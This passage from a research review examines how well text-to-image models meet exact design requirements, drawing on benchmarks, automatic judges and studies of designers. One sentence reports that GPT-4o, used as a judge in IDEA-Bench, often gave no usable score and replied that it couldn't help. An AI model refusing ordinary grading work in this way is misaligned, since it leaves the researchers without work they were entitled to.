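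The automatic labels agreed only weakly with the human ones, so the models' ranking is more informative than their scores. The open models did best when the prompt used an opposite instead of a negation, such as "dirty" as the opposite of "clean", and worst with phrases like "no streetlights". Asking for "an armrest on the left only" avoids naming an armrest on the right, but the model still has to draw one side without the other.

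### Default images

Midjourney, a popular image generator, returns a picture even for a made-up word. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied these pictures in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They use the term "default images" for pictures that closely resemble each other although their prompts have nothing in common.

The researchers wrote 130 short prompts from six categories: rare names, misspelt words, web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog words, abbreviations, and "glitch tokens" (strings known to trigger odd behaviour in language models). Midjourney 6.1 made four pictures for each prompt. Two researchers sorted the 520 pictures by eye and found ten recurring images, including a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

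They then changed one thing at a time. New seeds produced different defaults that shared only some motifs, so part of the original resemblance came from using the same seed throughout. Adding a style such as cubism changed the look but kept the motif. Combining two of the prompts still produced defaults, but combining twenty rarely did. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar defaults, and older versions produced more surreal ones.

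The test most relevant to designers used the unfamiliar terms in longer prompts. The familiar words then determined the image, and the default picture of a woman with a bird no longer appeared. A full chair brief is therefore unlikely to produce that picture, but an obscure name for a woodworking joint might have no effect on the image, even if the chair looks convincing otherwise.

To look for defaults in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues analysed 757,728 Midjourney pictures made from prompts of at most 25 characters. Just under 5 per cent fell into clusters of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. This figure is not an estimate for Midjourney as a whole, because they left out longer prompts and chose the clustering thresholds after inspecting results.

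They also asked 48 people to rate four pictures against their prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly swapped part of the prompt for an invented word before generating:

| Picture | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| "Raven" swapped out, subtle difference | 4.9 |
| "Leaves and flowers" swapped out, noticeable difference | 2.6 |
| Prompt unchanged, picture matches | 4.6 |
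| Default image | 2.4 |

People disliked mismatches they could easily see. They were as satisfied with the picture made without the word "raven" as with the one that matched its prompt. However, each condition had only one picture, so the subject and style may also have affected their satisfaction.

### Tuning on human preferences

Such ratings matter because developers use human judgements to tune image models. People compare pictures, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the generator further to produce pictures with high predicted scores. Simonen and colleagues cite ImageReward, a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. Users consistently gave higher ratings to pictures from generators tuned with it.

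A common form of this tuning also penalises the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is a picture, $c$ the prompt, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model draws three legs half the time. If judges check the legs, the three-legged pictures earn more reward and become more common. If judges go by looks and find four-legged chairs more elegant, tuning works against the request. A difference of one unit in $r/\beta$ in favour of four legs would cut the share of three-legged chairs from 50 to 27 per cent.

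Reward models are poor at checking exclusions. Elfatairy and colleagues compared several scoring methods, including ImageReward, with human judgements of whether pictures met their prompts. The similarity and reward scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.28 with those judgements, compared with 0.65 for the benchmark's own detector, and couldn't detect whether a negated requirement was met. Tuning on such a score would do little to remove the right armrest. Neither study compared the same model before and after tuning, so it's unclear whether tuning makes adherence worse.

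### Design fixation

Designers use "fixation" for a person's tendency to stay close to familiar solutions. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to image generators. Ten novice designers aged 20 to 26 used ChatGPT and Midjourney to create innovative office chairs, and submitted 96 designs.

Eight of the ten participants noticed repetition in the images. Only two of the 96 images showed the chair from the front, and most of the others used a 45-degree view. The armrests and bases also varied little from image to image. Midjourney often applied a new theme, such as Mondrian-style blocks of colour or a puzzle pattern, to the surface of a standard chair. When one participant asked for a neck brace, the image didn't show it properly.

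The researchers also compared the designs with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design contest. By a measure of visual difference, the Midjourney chairs were about 15 per cent less varied in shape and 17 per cent in colour, but only 2 per cent in texture. The contest entries are a demanding baseline because they came from many designers and stood out for their originality. Nearly all the participants also pasted ChatGPT's text into Midjourney unchanged, so some of the sameness may have come from the prompts. The neck brace is better evidence of a missed requirement, but it is a single case.

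### When the usual version is the right one

The same learned patterns are useful when a prompt leaves out a detail. Most people who ask for a chair want four legs and don't need to say so. If a model treated every number of legs from one to eight as equally likely, seven in eight of their chairs would have the wrong number. Chen and colleagues also list advantages of fixation, including speed, consistency across a series and reliance on proven designs.

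A model can follow unusual requests and still keep these defaults. In the invented example, detailed captions with few errors raised the chance of three legs to 89 per cent when the prompt asked for them. But 99 per cent of the chairs in the training set still had four legs, so a prompt that didn't mention legs would nearly always produce four.

The defaults are not always sensible, however. Zheng and colleagues removed every mention of one attribute from the captions and left the videos unchanged. When the captions omitted direction, the models still produced a normal mix of directions, because the captions gave the start and end positions. When the captions omitted colour or size, the models drifted away from the mix in the training videos, and the colours they favoured depended on the random seed of the training run. A model may therefore make an oak frame brown because oak is brown, but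 its choice of cushion colour could be due to chance in training.

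## How well do current models meet exact requirements?

The best current models get nearly every simple request right, such as two objects in two colours, but they still fail most of the prompts that researchers have picked for their difficulty. A chair brief with eight requirements falls between the two. How often a model would meet all eight depends on how hard each one is and whether failures tend to occur in the same pictures. Published scores also depend on how the pictures are checked, because in most studies another AI model grades them.

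### Four ways to check a picture

The cheapest method is a similarity score. CLIPScore uses CLIP to turn the prompt and the picture into one vector each, $t$ and $v$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(t,v) = \frac{t\cdot v}{\|t\|\,\|v\|}$$

CLIPScore rates how well a picture matches its prompt with a single number, so it can't show which requirement failed. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) found that it could also miss large differences between models. Two models had CLIPScores of 36.7 and 36.5, but the first got 39 per cent of counts right and the second got 66 per cent.

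GenEval, a benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, uses an object detector to outline each object it recognises in a picture. It counts the outlines, compares their centres to check "left of" or "above", and cuts out each object so that CLIP can name its colour. A picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right. In a study of 1,200 pictures, GenEval agreed with human judges 83 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 points higher than CLIPScore's. But the detector recognises only 80 kinds of everyday object. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, it can count people but not their fingers, and it would also fail to count the slats of a chair.

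A more flexible method is to put yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words. VQAScore uses one question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability of "Yes". Li (2024) found in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* that VQAScore matched human ratings much better than CLIPScore did. TIFA uses a separate question for each detail and scores the image by the share of right answers. The individual answers show which details are wrong.

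Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combined the two ideas in a method called Soft-TIFA. It asks about each of the $N$ parts of a prompt, takes the probability $P(a_i)$ that the judge gives to the right answer, and combines these probabilities in a geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

If the judge gives 0.99 to seven of the chair's requirements and 0.05 to the number of legs, the ordinary average is 0.87 but the geometric mean is 0.68, so one clear failure lowers the geometric mean more. Soft-TIFA scored a correct picture higher than an incorrect one 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for VQAScore and 91.6 per cent for TIFA.

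The fourth method is preference voting, as on Arena, but a vote doesn't show whether the losing image of a chair had the wrong number of legs or just worse lighting.

### GenEval from 0.61 to 0.90

The best model in the original GenEval study, IF-XL, scored 0.61. It drew a single object correctly 97 per cent of the time, but got only 35 per cent of two-colour prompts and 13 per cent of position prompts right. Recent models score about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). *RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 with a method that checks each picture against the prompt's requirements and tries again.

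People give the newer models even higher marks. Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each GenEval picture from eight models, which produced more than 23,000 judgements. These are some of the results with the original prompts:

| Model | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
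| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

When a language model expanded the prompts first, FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image all received human scores between 94.8 and 96.7.

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap benchmark drift. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When a newer model drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and the picture failed. *EPIC* (2026) reports the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-5.5 re-checked 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and rated 190 as meeting their prompts. But some of the gap may have existed from the start. In the original study, human judges gave IF-XL 0.72, already well above its automatic score.

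Automatic GenEval scores probably exaggerate how often newer models get counts and positions wrong. The benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so close to full marks that it is of little use for comparing them.

The progress on GenEval is real, but the test is narrow. Its prompts contain one or two common objects, and its counts stop at four. A high score shows that a model can meet one or two simple requirements at a time. It gives little information about whether the model can draw a chair that meets eight requirements, including a count of five.

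### When every requirement has to be met

A workshop needs all eight details to be right. The strict score captures this by giving the share of test prompts for which a picture meets every checked requirement. If a model meets each of $n$ requirements with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, then

$$P(\text{all met}) = p^{\,n}$$

A model that meets each of the eight requirements 95 per cent of the time meets all eight in 66 per cent of pictures, and one that meets each 90 per cent of the time does so in 43 per cent. The average picture meets 7.6 requirements for the first model and 7.2 for the second, so a score that gives credit for each detail makes both seem close to meeting the full specification. To get the whole chair right nine times in ten, a model would need to meet each requirement 98.7 per cent of the time.

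Failures may not be independent. If they tend to occur in the same pictures, fewer pictures are spoiled. A camera angle that hides the chair's left side, for example, might hide both the armrest and a leg. If failures tend to occur in different pictures, more are spoiled. Whatever the pattern, the result must lie between two limits:

$$\max\big(0,\;1-n(1-p)\big) \;\le\; P(\text{all met}) \;\le\; p$$

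If a model meets each of eight requirements in 95 per cent of images, it meets all eight in 60 to 95 per cent of images, depending on how often the failures occur in the same image. If it meets each requirement in 90 per cent of images, the range is 20 to 90 per cent.

Requirements also differ in difficulty, and the strict score cannot exceed the success rate for the hardest one. If a model meets each of seven requirements 99 per cent of the time and the eighth, a single armrest, 50 per cent of the time, its average success rate is 93 per cent. But if the failures are independent, only 47 per cent of the chairs meet all eight requirements.

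GenEval 2 shows how this works in practice. Its 800 prompts have between three and ten parts, where a part is an object, a count, a property or a relation. One of the longest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". People checked every part of the pictures for half of the benchmark. The third column below is a rough calculation of how many whole prompts each model would get right if its failures were independent and every part equally hard:

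| Model, with expanded prompts | Parts correct | Whole prompts, calculated | Whole prompts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 38% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 36% | 32.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80.4% | 27% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 76.8% | 21% | 22.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.7% | 13% | 19.0% |

The calculation comes close for all but the weakest model, but it overestimates success on long prompts. If a model gets each part right 80 per cent of the time, it should get a whole ten-part prompt right about 11 per cent of the time, but the average for the top four models in the table was close to zero. Each part seems to get harder as the prompt gets longer, as with the missing objects in FLUX.

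Whether retrying helps also depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. If it gets the whole chair right 43 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts give an 82 per cent chance of at least one correct picture. But if it wrongly draws a pair of armrests every time, retrying won't produce a correct picture.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

Judges' mistakes compound in the same way. A judge that answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, with independent errors, would fail a perfect chair about a third of the time, because it has to get all eight answers right.

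In tests, judges agree with people about that often or a little less. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the judge in *BizGenEval*, their benchmark of business graphics, gave the same answers as people 90.9 per cent of the time. Such a judge can still compare models well, because its errors partly average out over hundreds of pictures, but it is less useful for deciding whether one chair design is ready for the workshop.

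Vision-language models also drift. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three generations of Qwen's vision model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each generation's scores matched human judgments less closely on images from generators released after it. Asking about each part of the prompt separately reduced the decline.

Older judge models sometimes failed to return a usable score. *IDEA-Bench*, which tested models from 2024 and earlier on professional design tasks, gave its judges three attempts at every question. GPT-4o produced no usable score for 52.8 per cent of the questions, often replying that it couldn't help. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on under 1 per cent.

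Large counts remain difficult for newer judges. Hu and colleagues address this with evidence grounding, in which the judge marks the evidence on the image before scoring it. Suppose a prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The judge draws a box around each die and reads its number, then checks the boxes' positions and redraws any that are wrong. A short program counts the boxes and adds the numbers, so the judge doesn't have to estimate the total.

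On 117 hard questions, the judge agreed with people 68.4 per cent of the time without grounding and 91.5 per cent with it. On a wider set of 365 questions, the full method agreed with people 95.3 per cent of the time. In 13 of the 17 disagreements, the judge failed something that people had passed, so the scores it gave may be slightly too low. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, might have favoured Google's image models, but two OpenAI models each matched its answers at least 96.7 per cent of the time.

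### GenOlympiad

Hu and colleagues, from the Australian National University and the design company Canva, built GenOlympiad to find out where the best image models still fail. It was published in October 2026 and has 801 prompts, which average 199 words. Each prompt has its own marking program, and 557 of the prompts need evidence grounding.

Marking starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows dice and whether their top faces are visible. A picture that fails any of these scores zero. The hard questions follow, about two per prompt. The strict score counts a picture only if it passes all of them, while the relaxed score gives partial credit according to each question's weight. A picture with 23 dice that add up to 120 would score zero under strict scoring but get partial credit under relaxed scoring.

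| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 | 5.7 |

These results are for the original prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 did much better when a strong language model rewrote the prompts first, and models that draw by writing code also scored higher.

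OpenAI's strict score nearly tripled over four releases, from 5.2 to 14.9, but progress was uneven across the nine abilities that the benchmark covers:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-2.5 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | Twelve lines of verse that all end in "-ation" | 11.4 | 30.4 | 41.5 |
| Counterfactual instructions | A football team celebrating its defeat | 7.0 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
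| Symbolic systems | A molecule drawn from its written formula | 10.5 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | A scene in three-point perspective | 1.3 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Quantity and precision | Many objects, or an exact angle | 2.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Long-range consistency | A comic character with the same hat in every panel | 2.6 | 9.8 | 24.4 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets that land where their height implies | 5.1 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
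| World knowledge | The right time difference between two countries | 3.9 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Latent computation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 38.1 |

GPT-Image-2.5 is weakest at tasks that require latent computation, meaning the model must work something out before drawing. Nano Banana Pro does well on those tasks but poorly on world knowledge, 3D space and physics.

Hu and colleagues chose prompts that models fail, so these scores do not describe ordinary use. They started with about 1,600 ideas and tried them on five image models. They generally kept a prompt only if the models' average score was below 35, or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero. Other strict tests give very different results. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 on GenOlympiad, but Hu and colleagues report that it scored 74.6 on GenExam, a set of exam-style drawing tasks.

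The way the prompts were selected also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 were among the five models used as a filter, so prompts they handled well were more likely to be thrown out. GPT-Image-2.5 was not in the filter, so the rise from 10.2 to 14.9 may be partly due to the selection, and the rise from 6.0 to 10.2 is a fairer comparison. Nano Banana Pro wasn't in the filter either. The hand-written examples that guided the choice of prompts were typical failures of GPT-Image-2, so if GPT-Image-2.5 shares its predecessor's weaknesses, the selection would favour Nano Banana Pro.

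A model's score also excludes any task where the judge can't locate the evidence after several tries. This happened more often with weaker models, perhaps because the objects they drew were harder to recognise, so the table may overstate how well they did.

Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 on the whole benchmark twice. The strict scores were 14.9 and 14.2, and 702 of the 801 tasks (88 per cent) got the same score both times. If every task were equally likely to succeed, the two runs would have agreed on pass or fail for only about 75 per cent of tasks. Failures therefore depend partly on the prompt, and trying again will help less than a calculation that treats attempts as independent would suggest.

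The relaxed scores correlate strongly with ratings from three sites where people vote on pictures. Nano Banana Pro is an exception, since it leads GenOlympiad but ranks in the middle on those sites. A designer who needs exact work and chooses a model by popularity could miss the one that did best on GenOlympiad.

### Closer to design work

IDEA-Bench tests models on tasks that resemble designers' work, such as producing 3D renderings from sketches, posters and business cards. The best model, FLUX.1, averaged 22.5 out of 100, even with GPT-4o rephrasing the tasks for it. It scored 46.1 on tasks that started from text alone and 12.1 on those that started from an image. All five models that attempted a task involving three-view drawings, which a furniture workshop might well want, scored zero.

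BizGenEval, from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, tested newer models on similar work in March 2026. Its 400 prompts ask for slides, webpages, posters, charts and scientific figures, and most are based on real examples that the researchers collected. Each prompt has ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions, which makes 8,000 in all. The two sets get separate scores, with a heavy penalty for errors:

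$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2 \times \text{errors})$$

One error in ten gives 80 per cent and five give zero. The table shows the results on hard questions for four of the 26 models, with the average on easy questions in the last column:

| Model | Slides | Webpages | Posters | Charts | Scientific figures | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 82.2 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 93.7 |
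| Nano Banana 2 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 41.0 |

Because of the penalty, a score near zero means that the model usually missed about half of the hard details or more. Nano Banana Pro's average of 76.7 on hard questions corresponds to at least 1.2 errors per ten questions. If those errors were independent, fewer than three pictures in ten would pass all ten hard questions.

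BizGenEval also shows that models with high GenEval scores can do poorly on its hard questions. Qwen-Image, which has a published GenEval score of 0.87, scored 2.8 on them, and GPT-Image-1, which has a published GenEval score of 0.84, scored 11.2.

In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with professional artists to write 1,000 prompts, then tested 18 models on 56 aspects of an image, from lighting to product design. Each aspect gets 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass or 100 for excellent work. A Qwen model trained on more than 130,000 pictures marked by art-school graduates assigns the scores, and its ranking of the 18 models had a correlation of 0.92 with human experts' ranking. GPT-Image-2 came first with an overall score of 64.7. Alibaba made both the benchmark and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, which came fifth.

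An overall score of 64.7 combines failures with excellent work, and adherence with beauty, so it doesn't show how often a model passes. The scores for single aspects are more informative. GPT-Image-2 scored above 90 for graphic design and game design, but no model scored above 20.9 for anatomical accuracy. Since a pass is worth 60, at least 65 per cent of even the best model's pictures must have failed on anatomy. For physical logic, where the best score was 31.9, at least 47 per cent must have failed.

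### Which requirements are mostly met?

The leading models now usually draw the objects a prompt names. In GenEval 2, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99 per cent of the time. Models also handle the common properties of those objects well, though they make more mistakes when a prompt gives several objects different properties. In Qwen-Image-Bench, materials, colour harmony and lighting were among the strongest aspects across all 18 models.

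The best closed models now get most lettering right. Nano Banana Pro scored 86.4 on BizGenEval's hard text questions, its best result in any category. But GPT-Image-1.5 scored 40.4, and none of the open models reached 13. GPT-Image-2, released after that test, scored above 84 for text layout in Qwen-Image-Bench.

Models are less reliable at exact arrangement. In GenEval 2, Qwen-Image placed objects correctly relative to each other only 60 per cent of the time. In BizGenEval, Nano Banana Pro and two other models all failed to keep panel labels such as "(A)" strictly inside the top-left corner of each frame. Counting is also among the weakest skills in GenEval 2, which tests numbers up to seven. Counting results were somewhat better in Qwen-Image-Bench, where quantity and flat layout each averaged between 40 and 60 across the 18 models.

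Content that must be true as well as plausible is even harder for models to produce. One BizGenEval prompt specified a chart with points labelled 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12, and an OpenAI model labelled them all 12. *PosterHarness* (2026), a benchmark for scientific posters, concludes that image models can now lay out a poster credibly but should not draw the data figures, which have to come from the original paper. Hands, animals and objects that touch each other are also still difficult, because the parts have to fit together correctly.

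For the chair, a leading model would probably get the oak, the blue cushion and the carved "No. 7" right, and the brass feet and white piping fairly often. The three legs, five slats and single armrest are more doubtful. None of these benchmarks has a separate score for the number of parts in one object, so any estimate for the whole chair is partly guesswork. If the model met each of the five easier requirements 98 per cent of the time and each of the other three 80 per cent of the time, with independent failures, the average chair would meet 7.3 of its eight requirements and 46 per cent of the chairs would meet all eight.

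## What happens when designers bring their own requirements?

Benchmark prompts state their requirements in full, and whoever checks the picture doesn't need to use it. Designers start from their own idea, put part of it into words and decide whether the result is close enough. In studies of this kind of work, people mostly liked the picture as a whole, but their ratings of individual features varied more. Professionals in one recent study used image generators for early ideas but never for finished images. Most of these studies are small, and few check requirements one at a time.

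### Rating each feature separately

*ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a requirement-by-requirement test. The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each person specified three graphic designs, such as a poster, a logo or a package. For each design, they wrote a short brief, uploaded four to six reference images and then listed at least four key features it should have. The paper's example list, for a book cover about a magician, included a comic style and sparkles in the centre. The researchers withheld the lists from the image generator and used them only for the ratings.

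Each brief led to two pictures. ToMigo, the researchers' own system, first turned the brief and the reference images into a "design concept graph", a set of choices about things like mood, colour and lettering, with reasons linking them. The baseline skipped this step and worked directly from the participant's description. Both used GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's image tool, which also rephrased the input. Participants didn't know how the two pictures differed. They rated each picture as a whole and then feature by feature, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "very" well. These are the results for 280 design ideas:

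| Rating | Baseline | ToMigo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole design | 4.02 | 3.98 |
| Listed features, averaged for each design | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Standard deviation of single feature ratings | 1.25 | 1.29 |

The researchers' extra step did not improve on a demanding baseline, which used the same image model and the same automatic rephrasing. The two systems were equivalent within a margin of 0.15 points.

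The averages for the whole design and for its features are almost the same, but they don't show how much the features of one design differed from each other. A rough calculation can. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.25 for the baseline's single feature ratings but only 0.90 for the averages of each design. Squaring a standard deviation gives the variance, and the variance between designs and the variance within them add up to the total. The variance among features of the same design is therefore about

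$$1.25^2 - 0.90^2 \approx 0.75$$

This is nearly half of the total of 1.56, and its square root is 0.87, so a feature typically scored almost a point above or below the average for its own design. The figure is approximate because designs with more features count for more in the total, and part of the spread comes from how people use a five-point scale. A chair that scores 5 on six requirements and 1 on the other two has the same average as a chair that scores 4 on all eight, but a workshop could probably use only the second.

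The image model did not cause all of the low ratings. Hegemann and colleagues compared the listed features with the briefs and found that the briefs stated 49 per cent of them and implied another 35 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent contradicted the brief, were unrelated to it or followed from it only weakly. The researchers interpret these as changes in the participants' intentions. Participants wrote their lists before they saw any generated pictures, so the pictures can't have caused the changes, although the search for reference images may have. Separate ratings for the stated features would show how often the system missed something in the brief.

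In a second study, 32 people came to the lab, each with a design they wanted to make, and worked for up to 15 minutes with either ToMigo or a plain chat with GPT-4.1. Users rated ToMigo significantly better on both questions about the capability gap, which is the difficulty of knowing what steps to take. For example, they agreed more strongly that it helped them work out how to get the best possible design (an average of 3.88 against 3.07). The other questions, including those about getting an intention across, showed no significant difference, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large one. One person in the chat group noticed that the written summary of changes and the image were "often not aligned", so a designer told that the right armrest is gone would still have to check the image.

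### Why professionals finish the work themselves

*RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people whose pictures had to fit into existing work, which gave them less freedom than participants who can settle for a picture they like. They included graphic designers, an art director, an engineer and a marketing manager. Each brought a real task, such as making stickers for a video game, frames for an animation or an image for staff training. In sessions of about an hour, they tried the task in a chat interface and in reComposer, the researchers' own tool, which splits a request into editable parts such as subject, composition and palette. The tool generates images with current Google models, including Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro), which had the highest score on GenOlympiad.

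None of the eight designers used image generators for finished images in their own work. Four used them mainly to brainstorm early on, then discarded the pictures and did the rest by hand. One designer said that generators "get to 90% really quickly", but that "dialing in that last 10% is so difficult". The designers needed company-approved fonts and colours, or a character style that their company owned. Many of the images also had to match others in a storyboard, an icon set or a slide deck, just as the oak and the brass feet in a furniture catalogue would have to look the same on every page.

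The chat sessions also showed how a requirement can disappear without any fault in the model. The marketing manager first described a clay style to match the company's existing graphics, but left it out of the prompt. The model chose an animated style, and the manager didn't correct it until the researchers pointed it out at the end. Another participant had not described the people in a customer scene. Once the model had chosen their faces and uniforms, the participant stopped making substantial changes and explained, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created". Either participant might have given the final picture a good rating. Listing requirements in advance, as in the ToMigo study, guards against losing them this way.

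Participants made an average of 11.4 edits with reComposer and 4.8 in the chat, and six of the eight wanted to use reComposer at work. More edits could mean that editing worked better or that there was more to fix. The study did not score the pictures against each person's requirements, so it supports a claim about control but not about accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested the tool on benchmarks without a user guiding it. On GenAI-Bench, the planning step barely changed how well pictures matched their prompts (0.884 with planning, 0.883 without). On Qwen-Image-Bench, it lowered the score from 60.2 to 56.9. Lettering suffered most. Of the pictures judged on text accuracy, 23 per cent failed without planning and 46 per cent failed with it, often because placeholder text from the tool's previews ended up in the final image. The researchers expect this to matter less in normal use, when people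 type the lettering themselves.

All eight participants were new to the tool, and most were designers and other creators at one American technology company. None of them used generators for finished work. Their concrete reasons make this informative, but eight people can't show how common avoiding them is in the design professions. Freelancers without a house style to match, for example, may be easier to satisfy.

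### Good looks and fit to the brief

Users can lose sight of what they wanted, so some researchers ask outside experts to judge. In *Algorithmic Creativity*, Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026) gave 25 students half an hour with Midjourney to design a "Brutalist medieval castle in disarray", a task that a commercial art studio sets when it interviews new designers. Each student submitted one image and rated how close it came to what they had first imagined. Three artists from the studio, who knew nothing about the students, rated each image for visual appeal and for how well it fulfilled the brief.

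The students gave themselves an average of 3.62 out of 5. The artists gave 2.94 for fit and 2.45 for appeal, the reverse of the common complaint that generated pictures are beautiful but wrong. Professional artists probably have high standards for beauty, and this brief asked for a general form and a mood, which image generators do best. If the brief had asked for a castle with seven towers, fit might have scored lower than appeal. The students' rating isn't directly comparable with the artists' scores, because an image can match what a student imagined and still miss what the studio asked for.

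The students had also answered questions about their experience with visual design, AI and prompting. Only visual literacy, meaning knowledge and practice of things like composition and contrast, predicted how well an image fitted the brief (p = 0.009). None of their answers predicted how appealing it was. Canossa and colleagues conclude that image generators may make people's pictures more equally attractive, but that fitting a brief still takes training in design.

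The statistics are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The simple correlation between visual literacy and fit was 0.35, so visual literacy accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in fit. With 25 people, a correlation of that size is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The significant result comes from a model that also accounts for the other two kinds of literacy. The paper tested nine such relationships, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.0056.

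*The Unseen Hand* (Canossa, Toender and colleagues, 2025) examined how the same students had worked. Those with high visual literacy used more adjectives (a rank correlation of 0.61), covered more kinds of detail and referred more often to artistic styles and media. Those who knew more about AI tended to treat the brief as a precise specification and keep to its exact words. Even so, AI literacy did not predict how well the images fit the brief. Perhaps the design students understood "brutalist" better, and so could describe the style in other words and tell when a picture lacked it. Since each student submitted only one image, visual literacy could also have helped them choose the best one.

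The students with the clearest ideas were among the most frustrated. They wanted finer control than Midjourney gave them, and some wished they could start from a sketch. They saw the result as a starting point and would add the details themselves. Students with less design experience more often took ideas from the tool and were happy to do so. These observations come from a close reading of six of the 25 sessions.

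### The right garment with the wrong buttons

Several studies describe generated pictures with the right general form but the wrong details. *Transforming Fashion with AI* (2025) provides the clearest example. Its prompt asked for a baby's winter garment in cashmere, in a given Pantone colour, with a cartoon print on the chest and a 25-millimetre snap button on the sleeve. OpenAI's DALL-E drew the garment largely as described, but with what looked like ordinary polyester buttons. Google's Imagen 3 also got the buttons wrong. A second design called for enamel buttons, which neither model drew correctly. These findings are the researchers' own judgments of a handful of pictures, from models that have since been replaced.

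A newer example suggests that the pattern persists. In *EasyFashion*, Qu (2026) tested a system that produces sewing patterns as well as pictures, using five combinations of text, sketches and reference images. For capri trousers, all five combinations gave the right kind of garment. A reference image plus text reproduced the length and waistband best, while the other four combinations omitted details or got the proportions wrong. For a hoodie, three of the five produced something like a hoodie, but only one had the right length. These are selected examples, and some errors could come from the pattern-making stage instead of the image model.

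In architecture, the difficulty depended on the kind of drawing. In *Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation*, Paananen, Oppenlaender and Visuri (2023) asked 17 students to design a culture centre on a small island, using Midjourney 4, DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each student had just over an hour to produce a floor plan, an interior view and a sample of the facade material. Everyone had something to present, and the winning designs had a strong atmosphere. But the floor plans were rarely the black-and-white drawings architects use. They came out coloured or three-dimensional, or had layouts that made no sense, with doors missing. For the facade, many students settled for a simple picture of the material or a view of the outside, and some accepted images that did not meet their own criteria.

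Image models have improved a great deal since then. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, reComposer produced matching isometric, side, elevated and axonometric views of one building. But the researchers chose that example, and producing consistent views is a different task from drawing a floor plan with all its doors.

Kulkarni, Druga and colleagues (2022) reported a similar split between ideas and details in *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures*. They asked 14 employees of a large technology company, none of them professional designers, to make party invitations in pairs, once with image search alone and once with an unreleased image generator as well. Participants could illustrate a general idea, such as a giraffe driving a Lamborghini, in seconds. They struggled to control position, layout and lettering, and one found it "agonizing" to keep rewording a prompt just to move a figure's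 hand slightly lower. Later benchmarks show that the best closed models have become good at lettering, but exact arrangement remains one of their weaker points.

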